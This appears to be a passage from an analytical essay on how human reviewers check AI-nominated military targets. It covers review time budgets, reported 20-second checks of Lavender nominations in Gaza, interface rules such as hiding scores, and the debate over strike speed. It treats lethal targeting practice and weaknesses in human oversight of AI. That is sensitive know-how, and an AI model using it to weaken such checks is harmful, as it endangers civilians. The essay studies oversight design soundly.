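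The time budget's figure of 20 reviewers comes from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which 20 people matched the much larger targeting cell of 2003. Those 20 people did much more than review nominations, so the budget assumes more favorable conditions for reviewers than the exercises did.

Most of the work that disappeared was probably gathering data, but the time for judgment seems to have shrunk too. Project Maven's first director said that analysis took 3 percent of staff time. If that was also true of the 2003 cell of 2,000, its analysis amounted to the work of about 60 people. A cell of 20 has a third as many people for analysis, even if software does everything else. This comparison is rough because the 3 percent described different staff.

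The shortest reported reviews come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people as suspected members of armed groups. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch a phone now used by a fighter's wife, but not one now used by his brother. The officers also said that the army had checked several hundred names and found about one in ten to be wrong. At 20 seconds each, the 20 reviewers in the time budget would finish all 1,000 nominations in about 17 minutes.

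The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Drawing on 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim of reviews lasting seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

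I think both accounts could be true. The military's reply concerns what its directives require, while the officer described what he did. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level gets more names, which leaves the same staff less time for each. A log of when each nomination was opened and approved would settle much of the question. Without one, the 20 seconds should count as one officer's testimony, which other reporting contradicts, and not as a measured average.

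### Rules that direct attention

A force that can't give reviewers more time can still influence how they use it. The table estimates how many of the 14,400 minutes in the budget several rules would take. It draws on earlier examples of 1,000 nominations, in which reviewers rejected 215 and a novelty check flagged 235.

| Rule | Assumed extra work | Minutes | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before the score appears | 1 minute on each nomination | 1,000 | 7% |
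| Show contrary evidence and the second label first | Half a minute on each | 500 | 3% |
| Write a reason for each rejection | 2 minutes on 215 | 430 | 3% |
| Write a reason for every decision | 2 minutes on 1,000 | 2,000 | 14% |
| Block approval of flagged cases until someone takes a fresh look | 10 minutes on 235 | 2,350 | 16% |
| Make all three checks on flagged cases | 45 minutes on 235 | 10,575 | 73% |

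If a reviewer judges the video before seeing the score of 0.90, the score can't have influenced their opinion, so a commander may count that opinion as separate evidence. The main support for this order comes from the civilian experiment in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's. The West Point experiment used this order but didn't test it, because no group received the advice first. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

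Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that the software picked the vehicle. Staff could mix some ordinary vehicles into the queue so that reviewers can't assume everything they see is a nomination. Fifty ordinary vehicles would use 5 percent of the review budget and would also show how often reviewers approve something they should reject, which is very hard to learn from real strikes. Hiding the score does little for a commander who receives a line on a list and has no video to judge.

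If contrary evidence comes first, the screen opens with "stopped at four shops; civilian lorry 0.07" and shows "military truck, 0.90" underneath. A hurried reviewer may read only the top of the screen. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, argues that command systems should make uncertainty visible because AI influences what people see and notice. The argument rests on design principles, and none of the targeting experiments varied the order of the evidence. If nine nominations in ten are right, the contrary item will usually be unimportant, and reviewers may learn to skip it as they do an orange label. The rule also depends on the software finding the contrary evidence.

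Giving more time only to uncertain cases would miss some civilian vehicles, because the flags concern what a vehicle looks like. If the 235 flagged nominations get all three checks, the reviewers have 3,825 minutes left for the other 765, or 5 minutes each, which is just enough for a provenance check. In the earlier example, 76 of the unflagged vehicles were army trucks that now belonged to farmers, and only the search for civilian use would have revealed that. The reviewers would also spend 190 of the 235 long reviews on familiar vehicles. A force would probably do better to choose vehicles for long review by place as well as by score, and to include any vehicle near houses, however high the confidence in its label.

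Requiring a written reason for overriding the software could make reviews worse if only rejections need one, even though writing a reason makes the reviewer think and leaves a record. Approving would take one click and rejecting two minutes of typing, with 200 nominations still in the queue. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Normally this might make an officer slower to approve a strike, but once the software's recommendation is the default, rejecting it becomes the conspicuous act that carries the officer's signature. Requiring a reason for approvals too removes the imbalance but takes nearly five times as long. Reviewers can also satisfy the rule by repeatedly pasting "video checked". To prevent that, the form could ask which piece of evidence would have changed the decision, and someone would have to read a sample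 of the answers.

Warnings that people can dismiss sometimes fail when they matter most. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 170 people. Reviewers have to clear a warning that blocks approval, but they can do so without reading it, and with four of every five flags false, they have a reason to. A block should therefore have a narrow trigger, such as an image older than a set limit, and someone other than the person waiting to approve the strike should clear it.

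Oktenli, in the opinion piece *Military AI*, wants to build the block into the system. The system's authority to act alone would shrink automatically when a case falls outside the conditions that engineers have validated, or when calibrated confidence falls below what the stakes require. For software that only nominates targets, this could mean that a truck seen from an untested angle can't reach the commander's list until an analyst has identified it without the label. Oktenli points out that an armed force could write such a requirement into a contract and audit it, which it can't do with an instruction to trust the machine appropriately.

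A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 goes further. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to verify every AI-generated target with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment. If each check took ten minutes of drone time, 1,000 nominations would take 167 hours, or about seven drones flying for a full day. Much would depend on what counts as a non-AI source. An analyst who looks again at the same frame might catch a wrong label, but would learn nothing new about who owns the truck in it.

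### What reviewers never see

These rules apply only to nominations that reach a reviewer. The 0.85 threshold, which hid 280 real military trucks in the earlier example, also removes the detector's lower-confidence cases. A reviewer who sees only labels above 0.85 all day isn't reminded how often the detector scores lower, and may come to overestimate its confidence.

Sometimes the reviewer has no picture to check. *The AI-enhanced kill chain*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes Scarlet Dragon, a US exercise in October 2021 in which several systems searched a large area for a small target. To save time, satellites passed on compact estimates of where the target might be, which another sensor or a targeting system could read, instead of detailed pictures for people to look at. A reviewer at the end of such a chain could check the estimate only by asking for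 a new image.

The order of a target list affects which nominations reviewers check while they are fresh and which they check when they are tired. Klare reports that users of Maven can produce target lists by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Suppose the 20 reviewers work down a ranked list of 1,000 nominations and give each one the full 45 minutes. They finish 320. If the commander then approves the rest because time has run out, the ranking has determined which 680 targets nobody checked, and it was based on military value, which is unrelated to how doubtful the nominations were. A house where the software has located a senior commander may be both the most valuable target on the list and the one most likely to have a family inside.

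If a list takes minutes to make and hours to check, a new list can displace the old one before the reviewers are halfway through. A force could limit each new list to what its staff can review before the next. It could also have somebody examine a random sample of cases from below the threshold and from the bottom of the ranking. Fifty cases at 14.4 minutes each would take one reviewer a 12-hour day.

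### The case for speed and the reply

Some targets move before a long review can be finished. The crew of a truck-mounted missile launcher may fire and drive off within ten minutes. A 45-minute review then amounts to letting them go, and their next missile may kill soldiers or civilians elsewhere. Klare writes that US officials value Maven's speed because it lets them strike Iranian forces again before those forces can recover. Admiral Cooper said that the tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

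Procedures from smaller wars may also be too slow for a large one. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China, because the pace and scale would be quite different. The older, slower procedures were not especially careful either. Stanley describes analysts who watched drone video for sixteen hours a day, and people miss things when they work that long.

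Critics answered this case on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which is a forum of members of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The commission also entered into the record Abraham's article on Lavender and Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). The statement's signatories hold that AI is raising the speed and scale of attacks in ways that put accountability at risk, and they want companies and states to stop supplying AI for the chain of steps that leads to a strike. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

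Tests of the software can't show whether that has happened. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) observes that current evaluations of AI models reveal little about how they behave in hurried, hierarchical settings such as military operations, or how people work with them under stress. The experiments with officers and cadets have the same limitation. The West Point cadets answered under time pressure, but they had no queue and no commander waiting.

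The critics' argument is strongest where targeting sped up for reasons other than shorter reviews. Stanley credits Maven with cutting the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours, and with replacing a collection of separate screens. Neither change requires anyone to spend less time reviewing a nomination. Planned air strikes follow a cycle that starts 72 hours ahead, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that AI could greatly shorten. A 45-minute check takes about 1 percent of those 72 hours. The White House count also includes 1,450 industrial targets, and factories can't move during a review.

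Review would take fewer staff than the first day suggests. Giving each of 13,000 targets 45 minutes of review over 38 days would take about 21 people a day, each working 12 hours. If reviewers rejected nominations at the earlier rate of 215 in 1,000, they would have to examine more than 16,000, which would take about 27 people a day. These figures depend on the assumed review times, but even if the checks took four times as long, the force would need about 110 reviewers a day for a system that, by Stanley's count, already had more than 50,000 users.

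Adding reviewers can't help with the launcher that leaves in ten minutes. The only useful preparation is to find out beforehand which trucks in the area are military, who lives along the road and which sensors the detector can handle, so that the reviewer has less to check when the truck appears. The July bill deals with the most urgent case by exempting missile defence. A launcher on a town road is harder to classify, because it threatens the force as a missile in flight does, but the people in the houses beside it need the same checks as on any other day.
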